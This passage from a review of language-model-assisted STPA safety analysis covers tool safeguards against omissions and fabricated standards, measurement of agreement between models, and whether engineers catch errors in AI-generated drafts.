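Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, tried to prevent omissions through the software around the model. For every control action, their tool creates four empty slots, one for each type of UCA, and the model must fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply. This works only for control actions already in the control structure, which the model also draws. If the model leaves "cancel plan" out of a drone system's control structure, the tool creates no slots for that action, and the analysis still looks complete.

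The tool also searches the draft for warning signs such as vague wording and references to unverified safety standards, because language models sometimes cite standards that don't exist. It won't produce a PDF or email the report until the draft passes, unless an engineer gives a written reason. Such checks can catch a vague constraint like "the system should be safe", but not a precise, testable one that sets the wrong limit.

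Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to this type of tool. The hazards included a report issued with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. They used these hazards to derive eight principles for governing such tools, in addition to 21 for the analyses themselves. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of Claude models produced text matching all eight governance principles and 18 of the 21 analysis principles. A weaker pair matched three and 12, so the choice of model makes a large difference, at least on this task. The test was generous because the models' instructions contained the principles, but the researchers found that hazards specific to AI tools also appeared without those instructions.

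They also had difficulty measuring agreement between models. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement when models gave the same controllers different names. The current version divides the number of significant words two entries share by the number that appear in either, and counts 0.4 or more as a match. "Pilot commands left turn" and "crew orders left turn" share two words out of six, which gives 0.33, so the tool would not match them. Comparing meanings instead of words raised the measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points. Any claim that two analyses agree, whether people or models wrote them, depends on how their entries were matched.

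### Whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes

Both teams rely on an engineer to review the draft, so the engineer is in the same position as the clinician who receives a dose recommendation. The engineer can accept a wrong entry, delete a correct one, or approve a list that lacks an important UCA. A missing UCA is the hardest of these errors to notice because the screen shows nothing to question.

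The 22 irrelevant scenarios show that people who know STPA can approve entries that don't belong in an analysis, but it's unclear whether over-trust was the reason. The judges may have accepted the hazard list they were given without question, and nobody tested whether they would have been stricter with a human colleague's draft. Raeisdanaei and colleagues leave how engineers interpret and check AI-generated drafts to future research.

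They also suggest that a model can counteract an engineer's confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that one is right. A model could do this by proposing a danger the engineer had dismissed. But in their workflow the engineer sees the model's UCAs before adding any, so those UCAs may also limit what the engineer considers. Carlucci and colleagues raised a similar concern about the 250 loss scenarios that a language model wrote for their analysis of AI companies.

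Researchers could test how a model's draft affects engineers' analysis by using a system that experts have already analysed thoroughly. They would remove ten valid unsafe control actions (UCAs) from the draft and add ten false ones. One group of engineers would review this altered draft while another group worked without a draft for the same number of hours. The number of false UCAs left after review would show how often engineers accept wrong entries. If the group with the draft found fewer of the ten missing UCAs than the other group, the draft would have saved time by narrowing the search.
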